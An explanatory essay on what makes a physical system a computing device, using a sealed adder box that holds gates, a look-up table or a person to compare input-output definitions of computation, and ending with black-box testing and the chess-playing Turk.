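# What makes something a computing device, and does a person inside the box change the answer?

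## What is a computing device, and what is the puzzle about the sealed box?

A computing device is a physical thing that carries out computations. Pocket calculators and laptops are familiar examples, and a rock is the standard example of something that isn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that it is harder than it looks to say what the calculator has and the rock lacks. Some definitions consider only results, so a box that takes in questions and gives out the right answers is a computing device, whatever it contains. Others depend on what happens inside. The two kinds of definition can lead to different conclusions about a box with a person in it. For more than three centuries a "computer" was usually a person, so this case is not so far-fetched.

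### The first computers

The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest citation for "computer" meaning a person who calculates dates from 1613. Rapaport (2018) notes in *What is a Computer?*, a survey of attempts to define the word, that the earliest citation for a machine dates from 1869 and the earliest for an electronic device from 1945. The 1869 citation comes from a novel whose heroine runs her pen down a column of figures as if it were the pointer of a "patent computer". The word history *computer / compute* (2025) takes "patent" as a sign that readers still expected a computer to be human. By 1950 writers could use "computer" alone to mean a programmable electronic machine and expect readers to understand.

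In between, computing was a job. The Works Progress Administration, a US agency that found work for the unemployed during the Depression, set up the Mathematical Tables Project in New York in 1938. At its height the project had about 450 human computers and was the largest computing organisation in the world, according to NIST's *Prehistory*, a history page from the US standards institute. They produced printed tables of logarithms, sines and other quantities that scientists and engineers needed for their calculations.

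Few of the 450 knew much mathematics, so Gertrude Blanch, the mathematician who planned the work, had to turn published methods into worksheets that they could fill in (MAA, *Mathematics for the Unemployed*). For example, the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so anyone who has the natural logarithms of 2 and 3 (0.693147 and 1.098612) can add them to get the logarithm of 6 (1.791759). *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* (Roegel, 2017) explains that the project applied this rule to an eighteenth-century table to get the logarithms of composite numbers missing from it. Someone who knew how to add could fill in the worksheet without knowing what a logarithm is.

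Most of the computers only added. A smaller group subtracted, a still smaller one multiplied by single digits, and one or two people did all the division. NIST reports that because the workers did not understand negative numbers, they wrote in two colours and followed instructions on the wall. Black plus black made black, red plus red made red, and anyone adding black to red handed the sheet to Group 2. The colours stood for positive and negative, so adders could handle two numbers of the same colour, but a mixed pair required subtraction.

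The computers even checked their work by rote. People who use the same method tend to make the same mistakes, so having two people do every sum was not enough. Blanch had the computers take the differences between neighbouring entries in a finished table, and then the differences between those differences. For the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, the first differences are 3, 5, 7, 9 and the second are 2, 2, 2. If someone writes 17 instead of 16, the second differences become 2, 3, 0. When the project took on secret work in the Second World War, Blanch also removed units and physical descriptions from the worksheets so that the staff could not guess what problem they were solving. A British book of 1953, which Herbert Bruderer quotes in Communications of the ACM, likewise describes computers who were good with a desk calculator but perhaps "quite unable to explain the complicated functions which they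 are computing".

The arrangement goes back to France in 1791, when the engineer Gaspard de Prony began a huge set of logarithm tables for the new decimal system. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a middle group turned them into numerical steps, and a much larger group did the additions and subtractions, about a thousand a day each. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, quotes de Prony's observation that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers of the most limited intelligence, who led "an automatic existence, so to speak". This was one manager's snobbish impression of his staff, but the English mathematician Charles Babbage repeated it often and concluded that if people could do this work without thinking, a machine could do it too. That conclusion led to his design for the Difference Engine. Daston is more careful about the word "mindless",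 since the work demanded hours of close and exhausting attention.

### Turing's clerk

The British mathematician Alan Turing made Babbage's analogy between a clerk and a machine exact. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) set out to show that no general procedure can decide, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. He first needed a precise account of what a procedure is, and he got one by analysing what a person does when working out a number on paper. In this analysis, Turing calls the person "the computer", but "clerk" is less ambiguous now.

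The clerk writes symbols on squared paper, like the paper in a child's arithmetic book. Turing first replaces the page with a single long strip of squares, since nothing in a calculation really depends on the second dimension. Then come the limits on the clerk:

- There are only finitely many different symbols. With infinitely many, some would differ so slightly that nobody could tell them apart.
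- The clerk can take in only a bounded number of squares at once. Turing's illustration is a row of fifteen nines beside a row of sixteen: to see which is longer, one has to go along them digit by digit.
- The clerk has only finitely many relevant "states of mind", for the same reason that the symbols are finite in number. A clerk who needs to keep track of more can write more down.
- Each step is small. It changes at most one symbol, and the clerk's gaze moves no more than a fixed distance along the strip.

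The symbols the clerk sees and the clerk's current state of mind together determine what the clerk does next and the state of mind that follows. "State" has since become the general term for a condition of a system that, together with the next input, determines what the system does next. For example, a lamp with a single push-button has two states, on and off, and its current state determines whether a push turns it on or off.

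With the clerk pared down this far, the machine follows almost by substitution. For each state of mind Turing gives the machine one internal setting, and for the squares in view a scanner over the strip, or tape. This is the Turing machine, which is a mathematical object and not a piece of engineering. His first example prints 010101 and so on without end. It has four settings. In the first it prints 0, moves one square right and goes into the second; in the second it moves right again and goes into the third; in the third it prints 1, moves right and goes into the fourth; in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first. (The blank squares in between leave room for rough notes, which longer calculations need.)

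Turing admitted that any argument that his analysis covers everything a calculating person could do must in the end appeal to intuition, and he called such arguments "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". Other logicians of the 1930s, including Alonzo Church, strengthened his case by starting from very different definitions and arriving at the same range of calculable results. But Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, points out a gap. Human computers also used slide rules, which represent a number by a length rather than a string of digits, and Turing's analysis leaves out that kind of work.

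The same paper contains the idea behind the general-purpose computer. Turing showed how to write the table of settings for any of his machines as a string of symbols, or as one long whole number. The number for the machine that prints 010101 has 47 digits. He then described a universal machine that takes such a description on its tape and prints whatever the described machine would have printed. Similarly, a clerk who can follow any rule book will do a different job when given a different book. Fourteen years later, Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, introduced digital computers to philosophers as machines meant to do whatever could be done by a human computer who follows the rules in a book and has no authority to depart from them.

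### From rules on paper to physical things

A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with one output. Doubling pairs 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6, but the pairing doesn't include a method for finding the output. An algorithm is such a method, a finite list of exact steps that leads from input to output. Two people can compute the same function with different algorithms. To double 14, one might add 14 to itself in columns, while the other starts at 14 and counts up fourteen places.

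Logicians have a stricter notion of such a method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* states as four conditions. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions. If carried out without error, it gives the result in finitely many steps. A human being could, at least in principle, carry it out with only paper and pencil. It requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity. The third condition therefore still uses the human computer as the standard for what counts as a mechanical method.

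All of this is abstract, and an abstract object cannot have physical effects such as lighting a lamp. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. An abacus implements addition when the positions of its beads stand for digits and the sliding of the beads follows the rules for adding them. Computation can go on in different materials, a feature philosophers call medium independence. Maley mentions working computers made of gears, flowing liquid, marbles and Tinkertoys.

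The mathematics of computation does not supply a test for which physical things implement a computation. Maley compares it to number theory, which can settle whether 17 is prime but can't help someone decide whether the number of clouds in a photograph is prime. That person first needs a way to tell where one cloud stops and the next begins, which number theory doesn't provide. There is no agreement on where the equivalent test for computation should come from.

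The dispute is sharpest when nobody can look inside. Engineers call a system a black box when they know only what goes in and what comes out. Its input-output behaviour is the full pattern of which outputs follow which inputs, including inputs nobody has tried. For example, even if no one has yet multiplied 4,817 by 962 on a working calculator, there is a definite answer it would show.

### The adder box

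A sealed box has two dials on the front. Each dial can point to 0, 1, 2 or 3, so there are sixteen possible pairs of inputs. Three lamps show the sum. From left to right they are worth 4, 2 and 1, so 5 appears as on, off, on. In the table below, 1 stands for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one.

| First dial | Second dial at 0 | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 |
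| 1 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 |
| 3 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 |

This is the whole function. Suppose four such boxes stand in a row, none of them ever makes a mistake, and a delay in each makes every answer take the same few seconds.

The first box contains logic gates. A gate is a small circuit whose output depends in a fixed way on its inputs. It is a primitive component, meaning that no further computation inside it explains how it works. Each dial sets two wires, one worth 2 and one worth 1. One gate compares the two 1-wires and lights the right-hand lamp if exactly one of them is on. A second gate produces a carry if both are on. Five more gates combine the carry with the two 2-wires to run the other lamps. With the dials at 3 and 2, only one of the 1-wires is on, so the right-hand lamp lights and there is no carry. Both 2-wires are on, so the middle lamp stays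 dark and the left-hand lamp lights, and the lamps show 5.

The second box contains a look-up table, a stored list of answers with one entry for each possible input. The dials select one of sixteen slots, each holding three lamp settings. The slot for 3 and 2 holds on, off, on. Nothing in this box adds; whoever filled the slots did the adding beforehand.

The third box has a clerk in it. Turning the dials delivers two cards, each with two marks, and every mark is either a cross or a circle. The clerk has a page of rules:

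1. If the right-hand marks on the two cards differ, switch on the right-hand lamp.
2. If both right-hand marks are crosses, put a pebble on the desk.
3. Count the crosses among the left-hand marks, and add one if there is a pebble.
4. For a count of one, switch on the middle lamp; for two, the left-hand lamp; for three, both.

These rules are column addition in binary, and they give the right lamps for all sixteen pairs. The pebble is a state in the sense above, because the same left-hand marks lead to different lamps depending on whether the pebble is there. The clerk doesn't know that the crosses and circles stand for numbers, and is in much the same position as the workers under the sign about red and black.

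The fourth box has no rule book and no pebble. The person inside sees the dials directly, understands addition, thinks "three and two make five", and switches on the lamps worth 4 and 1.

The boxes are exactly alike from the outside, but many people who would readily call the box of gates a computing device hesitate over the clerk's box, and hesitate more over the fourth. John von Neumann's 1945 plan for one of the first electronic computers, which Rapaport quotes, gives them some support. It requires the device to do its work "without any need for further intelligent human intervention". But the clerk does the same work as 450 people in New York whose job title was "computer", and Turing modelled his machine on that kind of work. Rapaport also quotes the computer pioneer Arthur Samuel, who in effect defended counting the fourth box when he wrote in 1953 that a person doing a fairly complicated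 calculation "is forcing his brain to act as a digital computer".

The last two boxes have a mind in them and the first two do not, but we would need an argument to show that this affects whether a box computes. It is also not obvious whether the hesitation is about the person, who is perhaps a computer in the old sense, or about the box as a whole, which has dials and lamps and gives the right sum every time.

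## Can a device be classified by its inputs and outputs alone?

Several well-known definitions of a computer do not specify what is inside it. All four adder boxes, including the two with people inside, satisfy these definitions because they light the same lamps for the same dial settings.

Samuel's 1953 definition is the loosest. Writing for engineers who might never have encountered a computer, he described one as a data processing device that "accepts data in one form and delivers it in an altered form". Rapaport explains that Samuel had borrowed from the physicist Douglas Hartree a distinction between a computer's anatomy (its materials) and its physiology (how it works). In 1953 the anatomy was valves and magnetic cores, so a definition based on it would soon have gone out of date, and Samuel's definition is meant to be physiological. But it contains very little about how a computer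 works. It includes the word "processing" but no reference to an algorithm, which is why Rapaport finds it too general. Samuel adds only later in the article that the processing must follow rules.

A paper shredder takes in a page of data and outputs the page in shreds. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, counts shredders among the machines that handle representations without computing. Shredding a page has nothing to do with how the things described on it are related.

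*What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, by Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski, gives a stricter definition. It holds that a physical system computes a function *f* when there is a mapping (a rule that pairs physical states with abstract ones) from its physical inputs to *x*, and another from its physical outputs to *y*, such that *f*(*x*) = *y*. For the adder box, *x* is the pair of numbers on the dials, *y* is the number shown by the lamps, and *f* is addition. Two plain pieces of wood that slide against each other compute nothing in particular, but with the right scales marked on them they are a slide rule. Churchland and her colleagues wanted a definition wide enough to include brains, which work very differently from desktop machines. For example, cells in a monkey's parietal cortex appear to compute an object's position relative to the head from the position of its image on the retina.

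In 1992 Churchland and Sejnowski put the idea more briefly, saying that a thing is a computer when we can usefully read its inputs and outputs as the pairs of some function that interests us. Neither version specifies the method or how long it takes. The earlier paper admits that speed can matter a great deal, since an animal that needs several minutes to decide where to flee will decide too late to escape.

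In *What is computation?* (2008), the computer scientist Ian Horswill starts from problems instead of devices. Under his principle of behavioural equivalence, a person or system that reliably produces the right answer has solved the problem, whatever procedure or notation they used. Doubling 14 by adding in columns is therefore behaviourally equivalent to doubling it by counting up.

The principle covers "a person or system", so it can apply to a clerk in a box. It assumes that a problem has right answers, which makes it more useful for deciding when one computing device can replace another than for deciding what counts as a computing device. It also suits only devices that give an answer and stop. Horswill describes a short list of instructions for moving an X up and down a page forever. Anyone could follow them mechanically, but they never produce an answer. The software in a phone is similar,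 since it is meant to keep running. For these cases he suggests a second model, in which a computation is a series of commands for manipulating representations.

### Interchangeable parts

Engineers rely on behavioural equivalence whenever they replace one component with another. Suppose a scoreboard sends two numbers to the adder box with gates in it and displays whatever the lamps show. If someone replaced that box with the look-up table, nobody watching the scoreboard would notice. The clerk's box would also work, provided the clerk was fast enough and always there.

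These definitions also fit the medium independence of computation, since they don't mention materials. Transistors have replaced valves, and people are working on computers that use light or DNA. The philosopher John Searle, whose argument Rapaport examines, compares computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it must blend air and fuel, whereas there is no particular physical effect that every computer must produce.

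The fact that computing devices can be made of different materials is weaker support for ignoring what is inside them than it seems, because algorithms don't depend on materials either. Relays could have carried out the worksheets of the Mathematical Tables Project, so someone who insists on a particular method inside the box can still accept valves, transistors and DNA. The fact that one box can replace another is a better argument for ignoring the inside, but it shows only that the boxes are equally good for a certain job. A goat and a lawnmower can both keep grass short, but that doesn't make the goat a machine.

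### Sieves, threshing machines and egg beaters

Churchland and colleagues themselves note that their definition seems to make sieves and threshing machines computers, since both sort what goes into them. Suppose pebbles that are either 3 mm or 8 mm across are dropped into a sieve with 5 mm holes. If "falls through" means yes and "stays" means no, the sieve gives the correct answer to whether each number is less than 5. Rapaport quotes a question from the 1992 book about why a slide rule is a computer and an egg beater is not. But an egg beater whose blades turn five times for each turn of the handle multiplies by five.

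They first reply by accepting this. A sieve could count as a computer if anyone had a reason to care about the function it computes, though they find it hard to think of such a reason. We do care about the time of day, so they are happy to call a suitably shaped rock a very simple computer when it serves as a sundial. They also count a marble that rolls downhill and so finds a low point in the landscape, a task for which programmers write algorithms. They concede that this can seem strange if we don't know what problem the landscape represents.

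Their second reply is that the objection contains a sound intuition. We tend to call a device a "computer" only when its input-output function is complex and not obvious, so that discovering the function teaches us something about the device. Finding out what a sieve computes teaches us little, but the same discovery about the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, would be valuable.

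This is plausible as an account of when people bother to use the word, but less convincing as a test. The adder box has only sixteen possible inputs, and anyone who plays with the dials for a minute will see what it does, but that doesn't make it less of a computing device than a box whose function is harder to work out.

Vending machines are a harder case than sieves because people still disagree about them after careful thought. The philosopher Michael Rescorla describes a simple machine that takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins and gives out nothing, a Coke, or a Coke and 5 cents change. He offers it as an example of computation that involves no meaning. Shagrir replies that old-fashioned vending machines emit cans and coins but compute nothing. Under the 1992 definition, the machine qualifies once someone finds it useful to read the coins as numbers, which is easy to do.

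### What a user needs

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has developed the most careful criterion from the user's point of view. It comes from a debate about whether any physical process can compute more than a Turing machine can. The example of a radioactive sample shows why that debate needed a criterion.

Suppose we watch the sample one second at a time, writing 1 if at least one atom decays in that second and 0 if none does. If this went on forever, it would produce an endless string of digits. Since every Turing machine has its own whole number, we can list all the machines and all the endless strings they can print. But no list can contain every endless string, because a string that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on, is not on the list. There are so many more strings than machines that, if all strings are equally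 likely, the chance of the atoms producing one that a Turing machine could print is zero.

A lump of radium would therefore seem to outdo every computer ever built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recalls Turing's remark that a machine with a random element can do "more" than one without, and answers that doing more is not the same as computing more. Nobody can get the radium to answer a question. In *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* Piccinini accordingly requires that a process be "usable by a finite observer to obtain the desired values of a function". The encyclopedia spells this out as six constraints:

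1. Observers can read the inputs and outputs without error. Presumably these must then be strings of separate symbols, since nobody can read a continuous quantity with perfect precision.
2. A fixed rule links outputs to inputs. It is possible to state the rule without mentioning the process, and it stays the same for all the inputs of a given problem.
3. Users can repeat the process and get the same result, which also lets them check it.
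4. Users can set the system to whichever input they choose.
5. It is physically possible to construct the system.
6. The system doesn't break down before the process is complete.

The fifth constraint excludes some ingenious inventions, even though it may look obvious. One is a Turing machine that takes one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds and could solve problems that no ordinary Turing machine can. It might well meet the first four constraints, but there is no evidence that anyone could build it.

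The table applies the constraints to the adder box, the radioactive sample and a rock that is lying in the sun.

| Constraint | Adder box | Radioactive sample | Rock in the sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Yes, by dials and lamps | Output only | Output only, with a thermometer |
| Independent rule | Addition | None | None |
| Repeatable | Yes | No | Only if the weather cooperates |
| Settable | Yes | No | No |
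| Constructible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable | Yes | Yes | Yes, extremely |

The adder box meets the constraints with any of its four contents, because no constraint mentions what is inside. The encyclopedia's own argument that every algorithm is physically computable also allows "a computing human" to replace a Turing machine.

Shagrir agrees that random generators don't compute, but he doubts that a rule requirement can explain why. He is discussing a similar requirement in Piccinini's wider theory. A generator obeys the laws of nature, and in a sense it follows a rule from input to output, since pressing the button produces digits. But this rule determines only the kind of output, and someone who wants the sum of 3 and 2 needs a rule that determines which number comes out. The sample fails the third and fourth constraints in any case.

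The rock's failure is less certain, because it depends on how people use the rock. Suppose someone leaves it in the sun or the shade for an hour on a hot day, then feels whether it is hot or cool. If sun and hot both stand for 1, and shade and cool both stand for 0, the rock copies its input to its output. Copying is a function, and the user can choose the input, read the output and repeat the process. A sundial's user can't choose the input, because nobody can choose where the sun is. So a sundial, which Churchland and colleagues accept as a computer, fails Piccinini's fourth constraint.

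The vending machine also passes, and so does the sieve if the pebbles come in two sizes. This need not count against Piccinini's account, because the encyclopedia presents the six as requirements for any physical computation and adds that the list isn't exhaustive. They are good at excluding things that nobody could use to compute, such as the radium, but something can pass all six and still not be a computing device. To exclude the sieve, Piccinini's fuller theory relies on the device's parts and what they are for.

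### A box in the desert

In an example Rapaport adapts from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, someone in the desert finds a black box with a keyboard and a screen. After some experimenting, the finder concludes that the box displays the greatest common divisor of any two numbers typed into it. For 24 and 56, it shows 8, the largest number that divides both exactly.

The box is a computing device under all the definitions so far, at least if the finder is right about the untested pairs. It takes in data and returns it altered, its inputs and outputs are the pairs of a function that people have cared about since Euclid, its answers are reliably correct, and it meets the six constraints. It doesn't matter that nobody knows who built it or why.

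In the second version, the keys carry unrecognisable symbols, and the symbols on the screen have no obvious connection to the ones the finder types. Eventually someone devises an interpretation under which the box can be described as computing greatest common divisors. Rapaport asks whether this is really what it does. Perhaps extraterrestrials made it to entertain their children with pretty pictures, which can be read as arithmetic only through a very convoluted interpretation that may not always work. On Searle's view, as Rapaport reconstructs it, the box's purpose doesn't matter. If the description is accurate, the box computes greatest common divisors, and it may also entertain children.

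The input-output definitions have more trouble here. Until someone finds an interpretation, nobody can read the outputs as answers, so the box seems to fail Piccinini's first constraint. Nobody can tell whether it gives "the right answer" in Horswill's sense either, because nobody knows the question. Once someone has the interpretation, the box passes, although nothing inside it has changed. It would be odd if a box could become a computing device because someone worked out an interpretation in a notebook. The adder box has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a visitor who doesn't know the lamp code can't tell that on, off, on means 5.

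A natural fix is to require only that somebody with the right key could read the symbols, but then it matters what counts as a key. Suppose the desert box shows the same star whatever anyone types. An interpreter could read the star as 8 after 24 and 56, and as 3 after 9 and 6, and never be wrong, but the interpreter would be doing all the arithmetic. Suppose instead that the box uses ten strange marks, one for each digit. There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten marks to ten digits, but a few dozen trials would eliminate nearly all of them, and whoever found the box could then test the surviving key on pairs not used to choose it. If the answers kept coming out right, that would be due to the box. The convoluted interpretation in Rapaport's story lies somewhere between these two cases, and none of the definitions precisely limits how much work the reader may do.

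Rapaport also quotes a 1987 example of Goodman's in which the mechanism is a person. A student follows a Turing machine's instructions as an exercise, without knowing that they amount to Euclid's method for finding greatest common divisors. The instructor can tell from the pages of symbols that the greatest common divisor of 24 and 56 is 8. Goodman concludes that the instructor is carrying out Euclid's method and the student isn't. By the same reasoning, the clerk with the crosses and circles isn't adding. Even if this is right about the student and the clerk, it doesn't affect the input-output definitions, because they don't require anyone in the box to know what the symbols mean.

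### Whose interest?

A remaining objection is that these definitions make computing depend on what people happen to care about. Churchland and colleagues agree that it does. They argue that "computer" is more like "gem" or "weed" than like "electron" or "protein", which name natural kinds. Some gardeners grow baby's breath and others pull it up as a weed, and no experiment could show which of them is right.

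But the comparison makes computing sound more arbitrary than it is on their own definition, which also requires that the system's properties support the interpretation. A gardener can dislike any plant, whereas nobody can read the adder box as a multiplier while keeping the usual code for dials and lamps, because at 3 and 2 it shows 5 and not 6. People's interests determine which function they ask about, and a different code might reveal a different function, but whether the box fits that function under a given code is a matter of fact.

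Brains raise a more serious difficulty. The three authors are sure that nervous systems compute, and they say that finding out what they compute takes experiments. Yet they also write that a system is a computer so long as "someone sees an interpretation" of its states. Taken literally, this means that a monkey's parietal cortex computed nothing until neuroscientists became interested in it. In the same passage they say that the states "can be taken" as representing something else, which would mean that the cortex could compute without anyone studying it. This reading is better for brains, and for the desert box before anyone found it. However, it gives up part of their answer about sieves, because a sieve can be taken as comparing numbers whether or not anyone wants to take it that way.

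Piccinini thinks it is an objective fact that a laptop computes, however an observer interprets it. Shagrir, who holds that computing always involves meaning, replies that much about it can still be objective. The formal structure of a laptop's workings doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. What its states stand for does depend on people, but perhaps only on those who design or use it, in which case a passer-by's interpretation doesn't matter. The person who finds the box in the desert starts as a passer-by, but becomes a user by relying on its output of 8 to reduce 24/56 to 3/7.

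## What can tests from outside reveal about the inside?

The person who found the box in the desert tried some pairs of numbers and trusted the box's answers for the rest. Whether that trust is reasonable depends on what the box might contain, and the adder box is small enough that we can quantify this.

Suppose first that the box has no memory, so each answer depends only on where the dials point now. There are sixteen pairs of inputs, and the three lamps can show eight patterns, so the box might follow any of 8¹⁶ tables, or about 281 trillion. Setting the dials to 3 and 2 and seeing 5 eliminates seven-eighths of them. After fifteen different pairs, eight tables are left, and the sixteenth pair leaves one. The tester then knows the whole function but still can't tell which of the four boxes this is.

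If the box might have memory, sixteen tests aren't enough to show even which function it computes. A counter made of 20 two-position switches can count past a million, so a fairly small mechanism could give the right sum a million times and wrong ones after that.

### The pebble on the desk

The clerk's box can go wrong in a similar way. The clerk's rules require putting a pebble on the desk when both right-hand marks are crosses (when both numbers are odd), but they don't require removing it afterwards. A sensible clerk clears the desk after every sum anyway, but one who follows only the written rules leaves the pebble there, which adds a carry to later sums that shouldn't have one.

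| Before the sum | Both numbers odd | Any other pair |
|---|---|---|
| Clear desk | Right answer; a pebble goes on the desk | Right answer; the desk stays clear |
| Pebble on the desk | Right answer; the pebble stays | Answer 2 too high; the pebble stays |

Testing the pairs row by row exposes the fault at the seventh sum, when 1 and 2 make 5. But a tester who happens to leave the four pairs of odd numbers until last gets all sixteen answers right, and would find the fault only by repeating a pair such as 0 and 0, which now make 2.

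In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby turned the black box problem, which came from electrical engineering, into a general theory. In one case a secret, sealed bomb-sight had become defective, and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth repairing. In Ashby's theory, the tester records inputs and outputs, and can learn only what can be found by rearranging that record. A tester who knows nothing about the box has no reason to prefer one test to another, and might as well choose the inputs by throwing dice.

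The tester then checks whether the behaviour is regular. The literal-minded clerk's doesn't seem to be, because 0 and 0 sometimes make 0 and sometimes 2. One of Ashby's suggestions for such cases is to look for another variable. Someone who could see the desk would only need to look at the pebble. Someone outside can do equally well by remembering whether two odd numbers have come up since the clerk started. Ashby concluded that memory is partly a relation between a system and its observer, since we appeal to a system's past when we can't see enough of its present. This describes well what each observer needs to know, but the pebble is on the desk regardless of who is looking.

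Even an endless record of a device's inputs and outputs would not show which mechanism produced it. Ashby describes a heavy wheel on a spring, turning against the friction of a liquid, and an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With the right adjustments, any sequence of settings produces the same readings on both, however long the test continues. If the middle of each were covered, nobody could tell which was which.

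### How long does a test have to be?

Also in 1956, the American mathematician Edward Moore worked out what experiments can establish about machines with finitely many states. Two states are equivalent, in Moore's sense, if every possible sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. The literal-minded clerk adds another pebble whenever two odd numbers come up, so the desk may hold one pebble or fifty, but the clerk adds a single carry in either case. No dial settings could distinguish the two desks, so they are equivalent. A clear desk is not equivalent to either, because it gives a different answer for inputs of 0 and 0.

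Merging equivalent states produces the smallest machine with the same behaviour. For this clerk, that machine has the two states in the table, and any other two-state machine that behaves the same way differs only in what its states are made of or what we call them. Tests from outside can reveal at most this smallest machine.

If a tester knows nothing else about the box, no finite experiment can establish even its outward behavior. Suppose 500 sums have all come out right. A correct adder would produce these results, but so would a correct adder with a counter that makes the lamps show a wrong answer on the 501st sum. A similar counter could be added to any machine and set to outlast a test of any length. Testing several copies of the box doesn't help, since the builder could set the counter in every copy to one more than the number of sums in the longest test.

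The rival box needs extra states for its counter, so the situation changes if the tester knows that the box has at most a certain number of states, *n*. Moore proved that if two of those states are not equivalent, some sequence of at most *n* − 1 inputs will produce different outputs from them. The proof sorts the states into groups:

1. Put two states in the same group if they give the same answer to every single input. If this makes only one group, all the states are equivalent. Otherwise there are at least two groups.
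2. Split any group whose members give different answers to some sequence of two inputs, then do the same for three, and so on.
3. Stop when a round splits nothing. Two states stay together in a round if they answer single inputs alike and every input takes them to states that were together in the previous round. If the groups haven't changed, the next round makes the same comparisons again and gets the same result.

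Each useful round adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states. If we start with two groups, *n* − 2 more rounds are enough, for a total of *n* − 1 inputs.

A correct adder needs only one state. Comparing it with a box that has *n* states gives *n* + 1 states in total, so the limit is *n* inputs. Any fault in a box with at most two states will therefore show up in some sequence of two sums. For the clerk with the pebble, 1 and 1 followed by 0 and 0 reveals the fault. A tester who can restart such a box before each sequence can try all 256 sequences of two sums and be certain whether it adds correctly.

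Without a restart, a visitor who arrives after the first pebble can't remove it by turning the dials, so no test can reveal how the box behaved with a clear desk. Testing time also rises quickly with the number of states. A ten-state box built like a combination lock might give a wrong answer only after one particular sequence of nine dial settings. There are about 69 billion such sequences, and at three seconds a sum an unlucky tester would need about 6,500 years. Moore used machines of this kind to show that no cleverer method avoids the problem. Real computers have vastly more than ten states, so people who test them have to rely on knowing something about the design.

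### Answers beyond any Turing machine

A limit on the number of states can't help us confirm that a box does something no Turing machine can do. Suppose a seller claims that a box lights a lamp if the formula typed into it is provable in standard logic, and otherwise leaves the lamp dark. Turing proved that no Turing machine can do this. A Turing machine can imitate any machine with finitely many states, so if we knew that the box had at most *n* states, we would know that the claim was false.

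Suppose we test a box on a thousand formulas and it gets them all right. A Turing machine could give the same answers by following a look-up table for those thousand and leaving the lamp dark for every other formula. Some Turing machine can reproduce any finite set of answers this way, whatever the question, so no such set can show that a box computes a function that no Turing machine can compute. A box could therefore meet all of Piccinini's constraints on usable computation without its users ever being able to establish that it did.

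No finite set of sums shows that a machine can add all whole numbers either. But an engineer can open an adding machine and explain why it will go on working, and anyone can check a new sum by hand. With the formula box, even checking an answer is difficult. If the lamp lights, we can search through all possible proofs in order, and if the box is right we will eventually find one. If the lamp stays dark and the search has found nothing so far, the box may be right, or the shortest proof may be very long.

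We can sometimes show that a formula has no proof, for instance by finding a case in which it is false. But no method does this for every unprovable formula. If one did, we could run it alongside the search for proofs and wait for one of the two to finish, which would be a general procedure of the kind Turing ruled out. If the box gave a long run of right answers on formulas no one else had been able to settle, that would be evidence that it contained something unusually good, but this might still be an ordinary program.

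### Timing, mistakes and fatigue

So far the tester has looked only at the lamps, and the four adder boxes have a delay that hides how long they take to add. Without the delay, the tester could soon tell the people from the circuits with a stopwatch. The gates would produce an answer in well under a thousandth of a second. The clerk would need several seconds, and slightly longer when fetching a pebble. A person who adds by counting up from the larger number would take longer to add 3 and 3 than 3 and 0.

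In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a device takes to decrypt messages can reveal its secret key. In one common method, the device goes through the key's binary digits one at a time and does an extra multiplication for each 1. How long that multiplication takes depends on the message, so someone who times the decryption of many messages can work out the digits one after another.

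Mistakes also give clues to what is inside the box. If the carry wire in the box of gates breaks, the answer is 2 too low for the four pairs of odd numbers and right for the other twelve pairs. An error in one slot of the look-up table affects only one pair, every time. The clerk's slips are harder to predict, and probably become more common towards the end of a long shift.

In Ashby's terms, timing the answers only adds another column to the record of inputs and outputs. A patient engineer could build a circuit that slows down when it carries a digit and makes more mistakes after lunch. What we can infer from such signs depends on what we think the builder was trying to do. Someone who sells adding machines has no reason to make them imitate a tired clerk, but a showman hiding a person in the box would want that person to pass for a machine.

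### The chess-playing Turk

In 1769 the Hungarian official and inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen built a figure in Turkish dress that sat behind a large chest and played chess. It beat opponents including Benjamin Franklin and Frederick the Great, according to Evans (1939) in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton*. After Kempelen's death, Johann Maelzel bought the machine and took it around Europe and the United States. Before each game the exhibitor opened the chest to show the wheels and levers inside, then closed it and wound the machine with a key.

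A chess player sat inside the Turk's chest. Evans reprints an account by the Turk's last owner, J. K. Mitchell, who describes a seat on greased runners that let the player slide from one compartment to another while the exhibitor opened the doors. The chessmen contained magnets, and a small iron disc hung under each square of the board. When the opponent moved a piece, one disc dropped and began to swing, and another jumped up. The player copied the move onto a small board inside, chose a reply and worked the Turk's arm with levers.

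Many people guessed that someone was inside the Turk, and Willis (1821), in *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player*, gave a particularly good reason. In real clockwork, the key turns only so many times, and the amount of winding has to match the work that follows. The Turk sometimes made sixty-three moves on one winding. At other times the exhibitor wound it again after seven moves, after three, and once before it had made any, yet the key always seemed to make the same number of turns. Willis concluded that the key was connected to nothing, except perhaps a ratchet to make the noise.

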